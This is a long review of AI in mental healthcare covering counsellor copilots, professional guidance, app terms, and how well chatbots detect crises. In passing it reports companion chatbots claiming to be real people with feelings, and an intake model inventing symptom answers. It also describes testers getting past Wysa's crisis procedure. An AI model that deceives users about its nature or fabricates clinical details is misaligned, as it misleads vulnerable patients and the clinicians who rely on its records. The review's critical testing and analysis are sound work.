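Older evidence comes from blended care, which deliberately combines therapy sessions with digital components. Kabrel and colleagues summarise reviews that found it feasible and generally better than no treatment, with the clearest support for depression. That comparison doesn't show that the digital part helps, because the patients also had a therapist. Comparisons with face-to-face therapy alone are more relevant, and only some of them found that blended care had lower dropout or longer-lasting gains.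 Much of this research was on websites and apps without conversational AI.

### Helping the person who replies

AI can also help a person write to someone in distress. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*, tested this with 300 volunteers from TalkLife, an online support network. After basic training in empathy, each volunteer wrote replies to ten real posts. A randomly chosen group received suggestions from a program called HAILEY, such as replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!"

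Replies written with HAILEY averaged 1.77 on an automatic measure of empathy that runs from 0 to 6, compared with 1.48 for those written without it. This is an increase of nearly 20%, though from a low base. Other TalkLife users preferred the AI-assisted reply 47% of the time and the unassisted one 37% of the time. On the automatic measure, the benefit was largest for volunteers who found it difficult to write supportive replies.

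This is stronger evidence than the NHS studies because the volunteers didn't choose whether to have the AI. The trial shows that AI can help untrained people sound more empathic. But the volunteers weren't clinicians, and the researchers removed posts about suicide and self-harm. The people who had written the posts never saw the replies, so the trial couldn't test whether the replies would have made them feel better.

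*Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) studied an Indian crisis helpline where counsellors talk to clients over WhatsApp. From March 2025, counsellors could ask an AI "copilot" for a draft reply, then send, edit or discard it. Of the 56 counsellors who completed a survey, 98% found the copilot helpful and 79% felt less stressed when using it. One said it had drawn her attention to the absence of a client's husband, which changed her "whole perspective" on the case.

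Counsellors also complained that the drafts were repetitive, missed context or offered coping techniques too early. Their edits give some idea of what they thought the AI got wrong. They removed a question from 55% of the 27,778 drafts they substantially edited, and an expression of empathy from a third. Some preferred to let clients lead the conversation at first.

The study did not measure whether clients fared better. Pham and colleagues cite earlier work at the same helpline in which counsellors with the copilot scored higher on 23 measures of counselling quality, but higher scores don't necessarily mean that clients were safer or less distressed.

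AI can also help people who provide care by simulating patients for trainees. Trainees use the AI only for practice, so no one has to supervise it during treatment. Pham and colleagues suggest that practising with simulated clients could counter the deskilling that comes from relying on AI drafts, but researchers would have to test trainees with real clients and no AI to show that it does. In HAILEY's trial, about 70% of those surveyed felt more confident afterwards, but the researchers didn't check whether they wrote better replies once the suggestions stopped.

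Practice with simulated patients may carry over to conversations with people, though the only hint of this so far comes from training software. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) had a Google model practise interviewing simulated patients. Psychiatrists then played patients in live text conversations with the model. The trained version scored higher than the original in 77% of 60 matched pairs of interviews. The simulated patients evidently resembled the psychiatrists' performances in some useful way, but students won't necessarily learn as the model did.

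### What professionals expect

Rizzi, Fait and colleagues (2026), in *How professional logics shape AI implementation in mental healthcare*, asked 40 psychotherapists and eight GPs in northern Italy to try a chatbot on their phones for 20 minutes. The chatbot delivered a self-help course from the World Health Organization with fixed content, and used a language model only to make the conversation more natural.

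Psychotherapists mostly wanted the chatbot as an addition to therapy. A therapist would introduce it, connect it to the patient's goals and monitor how the patient used it between sessions. One group wrote that it should not replace "the therapeutic process". Therapists who treated children also wanted parents involved. GPs saw it as a first step for distressed patients who weren't in specialist care. They worried more about choosing suitable patients and knowing where to send anyone who got worse than about supervising each patient.

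The psychotherapists had signed up for a workshop on using AI "to support the work of psychologists", which may have encouraged them to see it as an assistant. Eight GPs from one district are too few to represent their profession. Still, the disagreement is informative because both groups could claim to keep a clinician in charge. A therapist who discusses the chatbot with a patient every week is supervising its use, while a GP who recommends it and asks the patient to come back if she feels worse is doing something closer to prescribing a self-help book. If the patient gets worse without telling anyone, the GP's arrangement may protect her little more than if she had found the chatbot herself.

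### What supervision itself adds

*A Scoping Review of AI-Driven Digital Interventions in Mental Health Care* (2026) calls for people to monitor AI tools because they are still weak at assessing risk and at getting timely human help for someone in crisis. These weaknesses are a good reason to expect supervision to help, but they don't show whether it does.

Researchers could test whether clinician supervision helps by giving everyone the same chatbot and randomly assigning half of them a clinician who reads summaries and can step in. Therabot's trial couldn't test this because staff checked every participant's conversations. If supervision lowered depression by one extra point on the PHQ-9, and scores had a standard deviation of six, a trial would need about 565 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Everyturn alone had more than 50 times that many patients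 in ten months, so a large health service could run such a trial.

Developers of AI assistants for clinicians often evaluate the quality of the text rather than its effect on patients. *coTherapist* (Adhikary, Rawat and Chakraborty, 2026) describes a small model that answers therapists' questions by drawing on manuals and textbooks. Experts judged its answers accurate and safe, but the queries were simulated. A correct answer about exposure therapy, for example, helps a patient only if her therapist needed it and uses it well.

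### Who reads the summaries?

Kabrel and colleagues expect summaries to reduce therapists' work, because a therapist would no longer have to spend part of each session finding out what happened during the week. Suppose she has 30 patients and spends five minutes on each one's summary:

30 × 5 = 150 minutes, or 2.5 hours a week

The summary may free up five minutes of each session, which has some value for the patient, but the session still lasts an hour and the therapist's week is 2.5 hours longer. Unless her sessions get shorter, she has to see two or three fewer patients or save the time elsewhere.

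AI-drafted notes might save her that time. Roca and colleagues mention industry reports and early studies in which such tools cut the time spent on notes by 40–60%. If this therapist spends ten minutes on each patient's note, she would save two to three hours a week, about as long as the summaries take her. She would then have 60 AI-written documents to check every week.

She could also skim the summaries. At one minute each, this would take half an hour, but she may end up signing off on decisions she has barely considered. She couldn't realistically read the full conversations instead. If her patients talked to a chatbot for as long as Kai's users did, they would produce 41 hours of conversation a week.

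Outsiders can't easily tell whether a review is nominal. At the Indian helpline, counsellors sent 94,209 messages while using the copilot and substantially edited 29.5% of its drafts. The remaining 70.5% includes both drafts they rejected and drafts they sent almost unchanged, so the figure can't show how often a counsellor simply pressed "send". A counsellor may also have read a draft carefully before sending it unedited. Pham and colleagues worry that asking counsellors to approve complete drafts favours speed over engagement with the client, and suggest offering smaller prompts, such as a safety flag or a single empathic sentence.

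Roca and colleagues recommend making clinicians actively confirm or edit anything that affects care. This would help them catch mistakes that are visible in the text, but a summary can also leave things out. The Google model left out at least one critical question in 61% of its simulated intake interviews, and it underestimated the urgency of 13% of 256 cases designed to expose its errors. It was based on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is small, so larger models may do better. The study also did not compare it with clinicians, who forget questions too.

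A clinician can correct a false statement about her patient if she knows the case, but she can easily overlook a question the AI never asked. The summary may even hide the omission. Raters found invented details, or recorded answers about symptoms nobody had discussed, in one of the trained model's 60 interviews with psychiatrists and in five of the original model's. Schmidgall and colleagues call for clinicians to supervise such systems. A list of the questions the AI did not ask would probably make that supervision safer than a better-written summary would.

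Some of the work would fall to care coordinators. Kabrel and colleagues acknowledge that these jobs are often badly paid and have high turnover. Suppose a coordinator is responsible for 400 people on a waiting list, and eight of them get seriously worse each week. The software correctly flags 90% of those eight and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. She gets about 46 alerts a week, of which seven are real. At 15 minutes each, they take 11.5 hours, and she may start to assume that new alerts are false. A higher threshold would produce fewer alerts but miss more of the people who need her. Kabrel and colleagues hope that health services will create new jobs for people trained to supervise clinical AI. If they do, any estimate of what AI saves should include the cost of those jobs.

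### When a clinician makes the result worse

Supervision could also do harm if the clinician overrules the AI when it is right. Pham and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone as evidence that people working with AI can do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. They also cite an experiment on medical decisions in which people working with AI did better than either did alone.

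The example of the triage tool shows how this can happen. The clinician misjudges 100 patients in 1,000 by herself, and the tool misjudges 50. Suppose again that she catches 60% of its mistakes, but that she now also overrules 5% of its correct ratings. She fixes 30 mistakes and adds about 48 new ones:

50 − 30 + 48 = 68

The clinician's patients are better off than if she had worked without the tool, but they would have been even better off if she had accepted all its ratings. To match that result, she would have to overrule no more than about 3% of the correct ratings.

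The result reverses for the unfamiliar patients. The tool is wrong about 200 in 1,000 of them, and she fixes 120 of those mistakes but adds 40, which leaves 120. With these numbers, her review reduces total mistakes if more than about 18% of patients are unfamiliar. A clinic could have her review only those patients if it could identify them first.

This evidence comes mostly from tasks outside psychotherapy, and counting errors gives every mistake equal weight. Missing one suicidal patient matters far more than giving several others an earlier appointment than they needed. A cautious clinician who overrules the tool mainly to raise its risk ratings might make more mistakes in total and still save lives. The helpline study doesn't settle the question either, because it had no group of clients who talked to the AI alone.

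Pham and colleagues suggest assigning clients who are willing to talk to an AI counsellor to one, with a human available if needed, and everyone else to a person. This would respect clients who want human contact. In earlier research at the helpline, about a fifth of those who suspected they were talking to an AI said they preferred a human. But preference is a poor guide to risk, because someone might choose the AI so that nobody stops her from harming herself.

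## What does clinical guidance ask of professionals?

Putting a clinician in charge of an AI tool protects patients only if she knows what being in charge involves. Professional bodies in the US and Britain have started to explain this. They agree that the clinician remains responsible for every decision, but they differ on when she needs a patient's consent and how much people should use chatbots without a therapist.

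Some of this guidance is binding and some is only advice. The *Ethical Framework for the Counselling Professions 2026* (2026), from the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP), took effect on 1 November and includes a clause on AI. BACP can discipline members who ignore the clause, and they risk losing their registration.

The American Psychological Association (APA) has so far offered only advice on AI. Its *Ethical Guidance for AI in the Professional Practice of Health Service Psychology* (2025) covers psychologists' own use of AI, and its *Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots and Wellness Applications* (2025) covers products that the public can use directly. Cooper, Ardalan and colleagues point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy* (2026) that APA still has no formal guidelines on AI. Their report, written for APA's psychotherapy division,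 isn't APA policy either.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence by Mental Health Therapists* (2025) gives the most detailed instructions.

### Before a tool sees any patient data

Utah's guidance tells therapists to find out how often and when a tool makes mistakes, and which patients it was designed for. A tool trained on people aged 21 to 50 may not suit a teenager or a pensioner. A model trained on many cases of postnatal depression in women in their twenties and thirties might suggest that diagnosis for a 28-year-old who has never been pregnant. Therapists should also check a tool again after software updates, since Tessa, a charity's chatbot, began giving out diet tips after one.

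APA's *Companion Checklist* (2026) gives psychologists questions to ask about a product, such as whether it comes with a sample consent form. But a therapist can ask them all and still find no trial of the product in patients like hers. APA says that large, high-quality trials are lacking even for tools built for mental health. Cooper and colleagues advise deciding early whether to use a tool, because turning it down is easier than removing it once a clinic depends on it.

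Therapists also have to know what happens to their patients' data. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wants them to ask an AI tool's vendor what data it collects, how long it keeps the data, how it protects them and who else receives them. Therapists or their employers should then sign a business associate agreement with the vendor, a contract that sets out how the vendor must handle the data and who is liable for a breach. A vendor's claim to be certified under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, does not replace this agreement. If the vendor refuses to sign, therapists shouldn't use the tool.

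Many general-purpose chatbots come with an explicit statement that they don't comply with HIPAA, according to Cooper and colleagues. Even without a name, the details that make a case worth asking about often identify the patient. In a small town, the description "a headteacher whose husband drowned last summer" would be enough to identify her.

### Consent that a patient can withdraw

Under Utah's guidance, a therapist needs a patient's consent to record or transcribe sessions, or to have the patient use a chatbot for anything beyond intake. She can use AI to draft her notes, suggest treatments or collect intake information without consent, as long as she discloses this and it doesn't involve recording. Patients can accept one use and refuse another. If a therapist can't treat someone without a tool the patient has refused, she should try to find them a therapist who can.

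BACP is stricter than Utah about notes. Its members must have informed consent before they put any of a client's personal data into an AI tool. If a therapist pastes her own typed notes into a program that tidies the wording, in Utah she should tell the patient, but as a BACP member she would need the client's agreement first. The American Counseling Association's *Recommendations for Practicing Counselors and Their Use of AI* similarly calls for explicit consent to any AI-assisted tool.

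Patients in Utah can withdraw consent to recording at any time, and the therapist should then stop promptly. The therapist should also warn patients that the vendor may keep the data it already has, if its contract allows. A patient who withdraws after ten sessions may therefore be unable to have those recordings erased, so she needs this warning before the first session.

### Reviewing the output and keeping the decision

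The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asks therapists to read all AI-generated text about a patient before it enters the record, goes to another provider or influences a diagnosis or treatment. They should also mark it as AI-generated, so that a later clinician or a court can recognise that the software may have made up a strange sentence.

Cooper and colleagues recommend that clinicians reason through a case themselves before consulting AI, because even a careful reader can easily miss what a summary omits. A clinician might, for example, write two lines on what she thinks is going on before she opens the summary. Cooper and colleagues also want tools to link each statement in a summary to the part of the transcript or chart it came from, which would make checking quicker.

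The professional bodies do not let software make clinical decisions. The ACA says that AI should never be the only tool for diagnosis, and BACP members must be able to show that they haven't outsourced their decisions. That is harder to show when a tool offers unrequested opinions. The Australian Psychological Society (APS) quotes a specialist who warns that some note-taking programs now suggest "next steps" for a client, and that clinicians may start to rely on these suggestions.

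Advice on maintaining skills is vaguer. In BACP's *Ethics and the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a member of the team behind the framework says that therapists should hand over their admin to AI but not the work that develops them as practitioners. This leaves unclear whether AI should write session notes, which are arguably both.

### Chatbots that patients use between sessions

Under Utah's guidance, a therapist who recommends a chatbot should monitor how the patient uses it, and should agree with the patient beforehand on how she will do so. In low-risk cases, she can just ask the patient about it regularly. At medium risk or above, she may need to read entire chat logs promptly, which would be unmanageable for a full caseload of heavy users.

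A therapist's legal duty to report dangers such as child abuse also covers these conversations, to the extent that she monitors them. If she worries about liability, she therefore has a reason to read less, even though reading more might protect the patient.

The clinician also has to find out what the chatbot does in an emergency. If it can't respond responsibly, she should either not use it or take precautions: consider how likely the patient is to turn to it in a crisis, explain its limits, and make sure the patient knows where to get help. She also needs a backup plan for outages. For example, if a patient does a breathing exercise with the chatbot every night, printed instructions would do.

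### Asking about chatbots the therapist didn't recommend

Many patients already use a chatbot of their own. APA's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports on a survey of 1,242 US psychologists in April 2026. More than three quarters said patients discussed AI in therapy, and 39% had talked with patients who had used it to diagnose themselves.

Among psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 15% said patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions. The share of patients affected could be much smaller. If each of these psychologists had 30 patients, and 15% of the psychologists had seen one case each, 0.5% of the patients would be affected. Only 6.3% of the psychologists invited completed the survey, and those with a worrying case may have been more willing to respond.

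The ACA wants counsellors to encourage clients to mention their AI use, while the APA tells clinicians to ask about it. Asking is safer because many patients don't bring it up themselves. "A lot of people talk to ChatGPT about this sort of thing. Do you?" is probably easier to answer honestly than "You're not using a chatbot, are you?"

A patient may also arrive with advice from a chatbot that contradicts the therapist's. BACP suggests that the therapist explore the advice as an idea, and challenge it supportively if it turns out to be harmful. APA recommends that therapist and patient agree on what the chatbot is for. For example, a patient with social anxiety might use it to practise introducing himself, provided that he then does so with people. APA also recommends closer attention to patients with OCD, psychosis or a history of self-harm, and to those who use a chatbot as a substitute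 for human company.

### An AWARE interview

Hudon and colleagues offer a structure for this conversation called AWARE, which stands for AI use, Why, Attachment, Reality and risk, and Effect on functioning. Suppose Martin, who is 44 and has been depressed since his divorce, mentions to his psychologist that he talks to ChatGPT most nights.

She first asks how often he uses AI, for how long, and what he shares. He spends about an hour on it in bed. He has uploaded a letter from his psychiatrist and several weeks of his ex-wife's messages. AWARE includes a question about other people's information, and Martin realises that his ex-wife never agreed to his sharing her messages.

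The psychologist then asks Martin why he goes to ChatGPT and not to a person. He says his sister is asleep at one in the morning. Hudon and colleagues think that why someone uses a chatbot is often more informative than how long they use it. If Martin spent the same hour using ChatGPT for job applications, the psychologist could probably move on.

She explores attachment by asking what it is like when he can't use ChatGPT. He finds it annoying but manages. He feels understood by ChatGPT, though he trusts his sister's judgement more.

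Reality and risk covers his beliefs and decisions as well as his safety. ChatGPT hasn't changed his sense of what is real, but he has been skipping his antidepressant since discussing side effects with it. When she asks whether he has ever talked to it about suicide, he says that two weeks ago he typed that his daughter would be better off without him.

The psychologist puts AWARE aside because it doesn't assess suicide risk. She asks about his current thoughts, any plans and access to means, as she would if he had told her this directly. Then they write a safety plan.

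She returns to the effect on his functioning only afterwards. He sleeps five hours a night and is tired at work, but ChatGPT also helped him write a difficult email to his daughter's school. They agree that he will call his psychiatrist about the tablets, leave his phone in the kitchen at midnight, and keep using ChatGPT to rehearse hard conversations with his ex-wife.

Writing "uses ChatGPT" in his record would give the next clinician very little information. Following the example from Hudon and colleagues, she might write: "Uses ChatGPT about an hour nightly when alone and low. Feels understood by it but prefers his sister's advice. Has skipped medication after discussing side effects with it. Told it of suicidal thoughts two weeks ago; see separate risk assessment. Sleep reduced."

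Hudon and colleagues developed the five areas from their own reading of the literature, and nobody has validated them. The framework's nearly 30 suggested questions could fill half a session, so Hudon and colleagues advise using it only as far as the case requires.

### Is any use without a therapist acceptable?

British bodies differ in tone, if not always in substance. The National Counselling and Psychotherapy Society (NCPS) takes a strict line on AI in the health service, where it would allow AI to do tasks such as booking appointments. Adrian James, NHS England's national medical director for mental health, is more relaxed. *Do not rely upon AI chatbots for mental health support at Christmas* (Newton, 2025) quotes him calling AI a "fantastic resource when used appropriately". He also warns that it can be dangerous and that people can't rely on it for everything.

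| Body | AI without a therapist | AI as part of care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NCPS | No substitute for a therapeutic relationship | Signposting, appointments, administration |
| APA | Not for psychotherapy or psychological treatment | May suit as an addition to ongoing therapy |
| ACA | Should not replace the human element | Assisted tools, with explicit consent |
| BACP | Can never replace "the human touch of therapy" | Members may use it after assessing the risks |
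| Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | Outside the guidance's scope | Intake, homework and even extra talk therapy, with monitoring |

APA's advisory doesn't cover digital treatments that US regulators have approved, and it accepts that some wellness apps without AI can be safe and helpful when people use them as intended. In June 2026, APA also published a guide for people who use chatbots anyway. It advises them to check health information with a practitioner, ask for strategies from research-backed therapies, tell the chatbot to challenge their thinking, and keep chatbot use from reducing their sleep or time with others. epocrates, a medical news and reference service, called the guide the field's first attempt to give patients usable rules instead of blanket warnings.

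The hardest case is someone on a waiting list, who has no "ongoing therapeutic relationship" for a chatbot to add to. APA lists whether AI can safely support such patients as a question for researchers. Zachary Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office and co-wrote its guidance, seems more willing to experiment. According to the SCI Institute at the University of Utah, he and the psychiatrist Nina de Lacy argue that policymakers should weigh benefits as well as risks, because nobody can eliminate the use of AI for mental health.

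### Evidence and professional judgement

The warnings about crises have the most direct evidence, because researchers have repeatedly found that chatbots respond badly to suicidal users and to delusions. The case for oversight by clinicians is reasonable, but few direct comparisons support it.

The advice to reason before consulting AI has partial support. Cooper and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which physicians followed subtly wrong AI recommendations even after training in AI literacy. This suggests telling clinicians to be careful won't be enough. The trial doesn't show that forming their own opinion first would have protected them, and it involved diagnosing physical illness, which differs from therapy.

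Asking patients about chatbots is sensible, but the guidance cites no trial in which doing so improved their care. Miller is unusually frank about this in *Counselling and AI*, a presentation for a BACP event. He opens with a "guess work warning" and tells counsellors that some of his advice will prove wrong.

The case for requiring consent and privacy doesn't depend on trial results. A patient has a right to know who is listening to her session even if the recording never harms her. Researchers could still usefully test whether patients understand the consent forms they sign.

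### Are therapists defending their market?

These bodies represent people whose income depends on therapy, and unsurprisingly they conclude that AI shouldn't replace therapists. Some of their members are openly worried. Moss (2025) asks whether the future of human therapists is bleak in *AI in Counselling and Psychotherapy*, an NCPS campaign page. Licensing also limits who can practise, which can keep fees high and waiting lists long.

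Part of the guidance gives grounds for this suspicion. Cooper and colleagues say that AI should assist people rather than replace them, and that this is not because the technology is immature. On that view, AI should not replace therapists even if a chatbot matched them on every measure in a trial. They may be right, but their argument is then moral, and clinical expertise gives psychologists no special authority to settle it.

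The professions' best reply is that a licence has practical benefits for patients. As APA explains, licensed providers have specialised training, follow a code of ethics, must report certain dangers and answer to a state board. In most US states, by contrast, any person or chatbot can use the word "therapist". BACP asks whom a chatbot's user can complain to if something goes wrong. A licence doesn't guarantee good therapy, but it does give patients a body to complain to.

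Under the guidance, therapists also have to vet vendors, check every draft and sometimes read chat logs, quite possibly unpaid. A professional body that cared only about its members' income would have little reason to make using AI so much work for them.

Still, the need to protect patients does not justify a monopoly for clinicians. Clinicians' training, oversight and accountability for mistakes protect patients, and a regulator could demand equivalents from a company: independent testing, a named clinician responsible for the service, and a complaints process with the power to suspend it. If a company met those conditions and its chatbot did well in trials, a professional body that still objected would need a reason other than patient safety.

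## Do responsible-use agreements and built-in safeguards protect users?

Professional codes don't cover someone who downloads a therapy chatbot on her own. She accepts a responsible-use agreement, which sets out what she may and may not use the chatbot for, and relies on the safeguards the company has built into the chatbot. The agreement usually excludes use in a crisis. If she uses the chatbot in a crisis anyway, her safety depends on the safeguards.

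### What users of therapy chatbots agree to

Wysa's *Privacy & Terms* has a lot in common with the licence agreement for Ash (Slingshot AI, 2024). Ash's maker repeats the agreement's main warnings on the app's App Store page.

| Subject | Wysa's consumer app | Ash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Professional care | Not a substitute for professional medical advice | Not a replacement for diagnosis or treatment |
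| Emergencies | Not recommended in a crisis | Not designed for use in a crisis |
| Minimum age | 13 | 18 |
| Illness | Not suitable for severe and enduring problems | Gives no medical advice or diagnosis |
| Changes to the terms | 30 days' notice | No prior notice needed |
| Disputes | Liability capped, with exceptions | Individual arbitration; no class actions |

In a plain-language version of its terms, Wysa gives eating disorders and psychosis as examples of problems the app isn't suitable for. Excluding people by diagnosis only works if they already know their diagnosis. A 15-year-old with early bulimia may think she is just dieting, and someone becoming psychotic often doesn't believe he is ill.

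Wysa caps most of its liability at the fees paid for the software over the previous 12 months, which for a free user may be nothing. The cap doesn't apply where the law forbids it, such as for death or injury caused by Wysa's negligence. Users also agree to cover Wysa's losses and legal costs from claims arising from their use of the app, though a court might not enforce that against a distressed teenager.

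The clauses on data are awkward for a mental health app. Wysa tells users of its newer service, which uses a large language model, not to share sensitive information about themselves. That advice seems nearly impossible to follow while discussing a divorce or a panic attack. Users also give Wysa a permanent licence to use what they write in providing the service, and Wysa anonymises their data for its own research.

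### Rules for people who build on general-purpose models

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also have usage policies that bind both ordinary users and developers who build products on their models. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit anyone from building or offering a tool that gives people tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". They also prohibit implying that the AI has professional credentials.

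According to the law firm Baker Donelson, the previous version, from October 2025, banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional involved. The firm interpreted the changes as an attempt to limit liability. The new wording applies more clearly to people who make tools for others. It doesn't define "appropriate" involvement, so a developer could argue that a psychologist's approval of the prompts a year earlier is enough.

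Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, if a product assesses, diagnoses or treats a mental health condition, a qualified person must meaningfully review each recommendation before it reaches the patient and must be able to change it. The patient must also know that AI was involved. Taken literally, the review requirement rules out building an autonomous therapist on Claude, because no clinician could review every reply in a live conversation.

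However, the rule exempts wellness content, such as education on sleep or stress. For example, a clinician has to review the advice in a course for people who can't sleep if the course treats insomnia by setting each user's bedtime from her sleep diary, but not if it only explains why a regular bedtime helps. Developers therefore have a reason to call their products wellness apps, and the conversation can drift from explanation into treatment without anyone changing the label.

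Both policies are also poorly suited to cases where someone confides in ChatGPT or Claude directly. They mostly regulate what customers do with the model, and here the customer is the person who needs protecting.

Openly released counselling models are harder still to control. Anyone who has downloaded one can run it on their own computer, where the developer cannot monitor conversations or cut off access. A licence might forbid unsupervised therapy, but to enforce it the developer would have to learn of a breach and then take the user to court.

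### Selling therapy and disclaiming it

Companies often advertise apps as therapy while denying in their terms that the apps provide it. KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist* counted about 45 AI therapy apps in Apple's App Store. One was called OhSofia! AI Therapy Chat, though the company warned in its privacy policy that the app did not provide treatment and was no substitute for professional care.

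Slingshot AI launched Ash in July 2025 with a press release headed *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy*. In slides for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the company describes Ash as a wellbeing app and shows it telling a user, "I'm not a therapist!" On the App Store page, it still promises "the precise modalities and therapeutic style that you need right now", and warns further down that Ash "sometimes makes things up".

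Wysa's terms exclude use in a crisis, but in its listing on the UK government's Digital Marketplace, where public bodies buy software, Wysa advertises "self-contained 24/7 SOS support" and claims that the app prevents symptoms from escalating. A health service that buys the app based on this listing might reasonably expect patients to use it in an emergency.

The founders of Earkick, another mental health app, at first avoided calling its chatbot a therapist, then adopted the word because users were writing it in reviews and it helped people find the app, Fortune (2025) reported. After Illinois restricted AI therapy, Earkick changed the description on its website from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care", but relabelling a chatbot does not change how safe it is to talk to.

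### Do people heed the warnings?

Wysa's terms run to more than 5,000 words, which would take most adults over 20 minutes to read. Probably few people read them before telling the chatbot about their distress.

Knowing about a risk doesn't necessarily change what people do. The participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* often recognised that they were becoming dependent or giving away private information, but this rarely led them to stop. However, the study recruited people who used chatbots at least weekly, so it would have missed anyone who had read a warning and stopped using them. Panellists at the National Academy of Medicine event said that educational material about chatbots often fails to reach the people who need it.

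A company could test its warnings by showing them to a randomly chosen half of new users and recording how many in each half contacted a service staffed by people after a crisis alert. Counting clicks on "I agree" doesn't show whether the warnings work.

### Disclosure, breaks and limits on scope

The simplest safeguard is telling users that they are talking to software. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, worked with psychiatrists from Stanford to test several apps between January and April 2026 (*AI Mental Health Apps*, 2026). Wysa and two school-based services, Alongside and Sonar, answered accurately when testers asked whether they were real. But in the organisation's earlier tests, companion chatbots routinely claimed to be real and to have feelings, despite their disclaimers (Fortune, 2025).

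Telling users that a chatbot is software prevents them from mistaking it for a person, but they can still become attached to it or follow its bad advice.

Some products also encourage users to end a conversation. In Slingshot's slides, a tired user tells Ash at three in the morning that she is enjoying the conversation. Ash suggests that she get some rest, while an unnamed general-purpose AI proposes more topics. Slingshot chose the example, so it shows what Ash is meant to do but not how often Ash does it.

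Alongside closes the chat after 60 messages in three hours and gives the numbers for emergency and crisis lines. Few people would reach that limit in ordinary use, since Therabot's users sent about 260 messages in eight weeks. Those who do may be the ones in most trouble, and they can open ChatGPT instead. Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues found proposals for daily limits and for encouraging offline activities, but these proposals are not evidence that users comply.

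Other safeguards restrict what the chatbot can talk about or how it replies. Wysa combines a language model with decision trees and clinician-approved replies, and the company says the model can't generate answers freely. This should prevent some bizarre or dangerous replies, but a reply that clinicians approved for general use may still be wrong for a particular user. When a tester mentioned vomiting to feel better, Wysa offered breathing exercises. These are harmless in themselves, but someone who may have bulimia needs to see a doctor.

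### How well do chatbots detect a crisis?

Developers often test crisis detection on a small set of invented messages. *Copewell* (2026) reports that its wellness chatbot detected all 30 crisis scenarios in its test, but also tended to treat exaggerated everyday remarks as emergencies. A chatbot that misses about one crisis in ten could still detect all 30.

*Beyond Simulations* is more informative because it examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash. Ash has two safeguards: the chatbot is trained to respond to suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and a separate classifier scans the user's messages and displays a banner with crisis resources. In the study, a language model searched the conversations for signs of risk, and clinicians reviewed those it had flagged but the classifier had missed.

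They confirmed 80 conversations involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the classifier had missed. It had caught 456 of those the judge flagged. Even if all 456 were genuine, the classifier caught at most about 85% of the genuine cases in this group. The chatbot acted as a second layer of protection, providing crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed conversations. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm, which the chatbot understood and the classifier didn't.

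To look for cases that the judge might also have missed, clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. The study concludes that failures probably affect no more than 0.5% of conversations. But only 1% of the conversations involved such risk, so a failure rate of 0.5% would mean missing half of those, and six cases are too few to rule this out.

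Most of the researchers work for Slingshot, and they studied only users who had agreed to share their data. They counted a conversation as a success if the user received crisis resources, whether or not she used them. In one of the three failures, the user later wrote that her urge to cut herself had gone after talking to Ash. The result is good evidence that Ash usually offers a crisis number, but it can't show how many people this made safer.

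Warning signs are harder to detect when they are spread over a conversation. Common Sense Media's testers posed as teenagers and revealed their problems gradually. One mentioned vomiting, extreme exercise and red marks on the knuckles, a recognised sign of repeated self-induced vomiting. Wysa activated its crisis procedure only when the tester named a laxative. It also treated signs of mania and psychosis as creativity or a love of nature. Common Sense Media (2025) had found a similar pattern in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI the previous November. These chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide but still missed other conditions.

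The testers also found ways around Wysa's safeguards that a real teenager could easily find by accident. When a user mentioned suicide or self-harm, Wysa offered several replies to choose from, including "You misunderstood", which ended the crisis procedure without further questions. Wysa also lost a safety plan that a tester had made earlier the same day. Its terms set a minimum age of 13, but the app never asked users their age.

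In the consumer apps, starting a new chat erased all trace of a crisis. This complicates the National Academy of Medicine panel's proposal to limit conversations or reset a chatbot's memory every day so that harmful ideas don't build up. The proposal has some support, since chatbots in the *DelusionEval* tests more often failed to discourage self-harm in long conversations. But a daily reset would also erase signs that a user was suicidal the day before. Developers could avoid this by clearing the conversation while keeping a separate record of recent risk, though users would need to know that the record exists.

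### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate detector raises many false alarms when crises are rare. Suppose 500 of 100,000 conversations involve acute risk, and a detector flags 95% of those (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 95% of the others (its specificity). It would flag 475 risky conversations and 4,975 that involve no acute risk.

| | Acute risk | No acute risk | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
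| Flagged | 475 | 4,975 | 5,450 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 94,525 | 94,550 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Only 475 of the 5,450 alerts, or about 9%, are true. If clinicians spend ten minutes on each alert, reviewing them all takes about 908 hours, or a 35-hour week for 26 people. More than 23 of those 26 would in effect be checking false alarms. Reviewing alerts also won't find the 25 people the detector misses.

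This problem can be hard to see in published accuracy figures. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports a filter with 96.7% sensitivity and 97.8% specificity for suicide risk, and 87.5% of its alerts in the test were correct. But about one in seven test conversations involved suicide. If only one in 200 did, as in the example, the same filter would correctly flag about 484 people and raise about 2,190 false alarms, so only 18% of its alerts would be correct.

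*aipsy-judge* (2026) presents a model that screens conversations for crises on the user's own computer. The model detects 92% of crises and tends to flag too many conversations. The paper argues that false alarms are the safer error, because someone can check a flagged conversation again, while a missed crisis could lead to a death. This is right for any single conversation, but checking 4,975 false alarms can delay the response to a real crisis.

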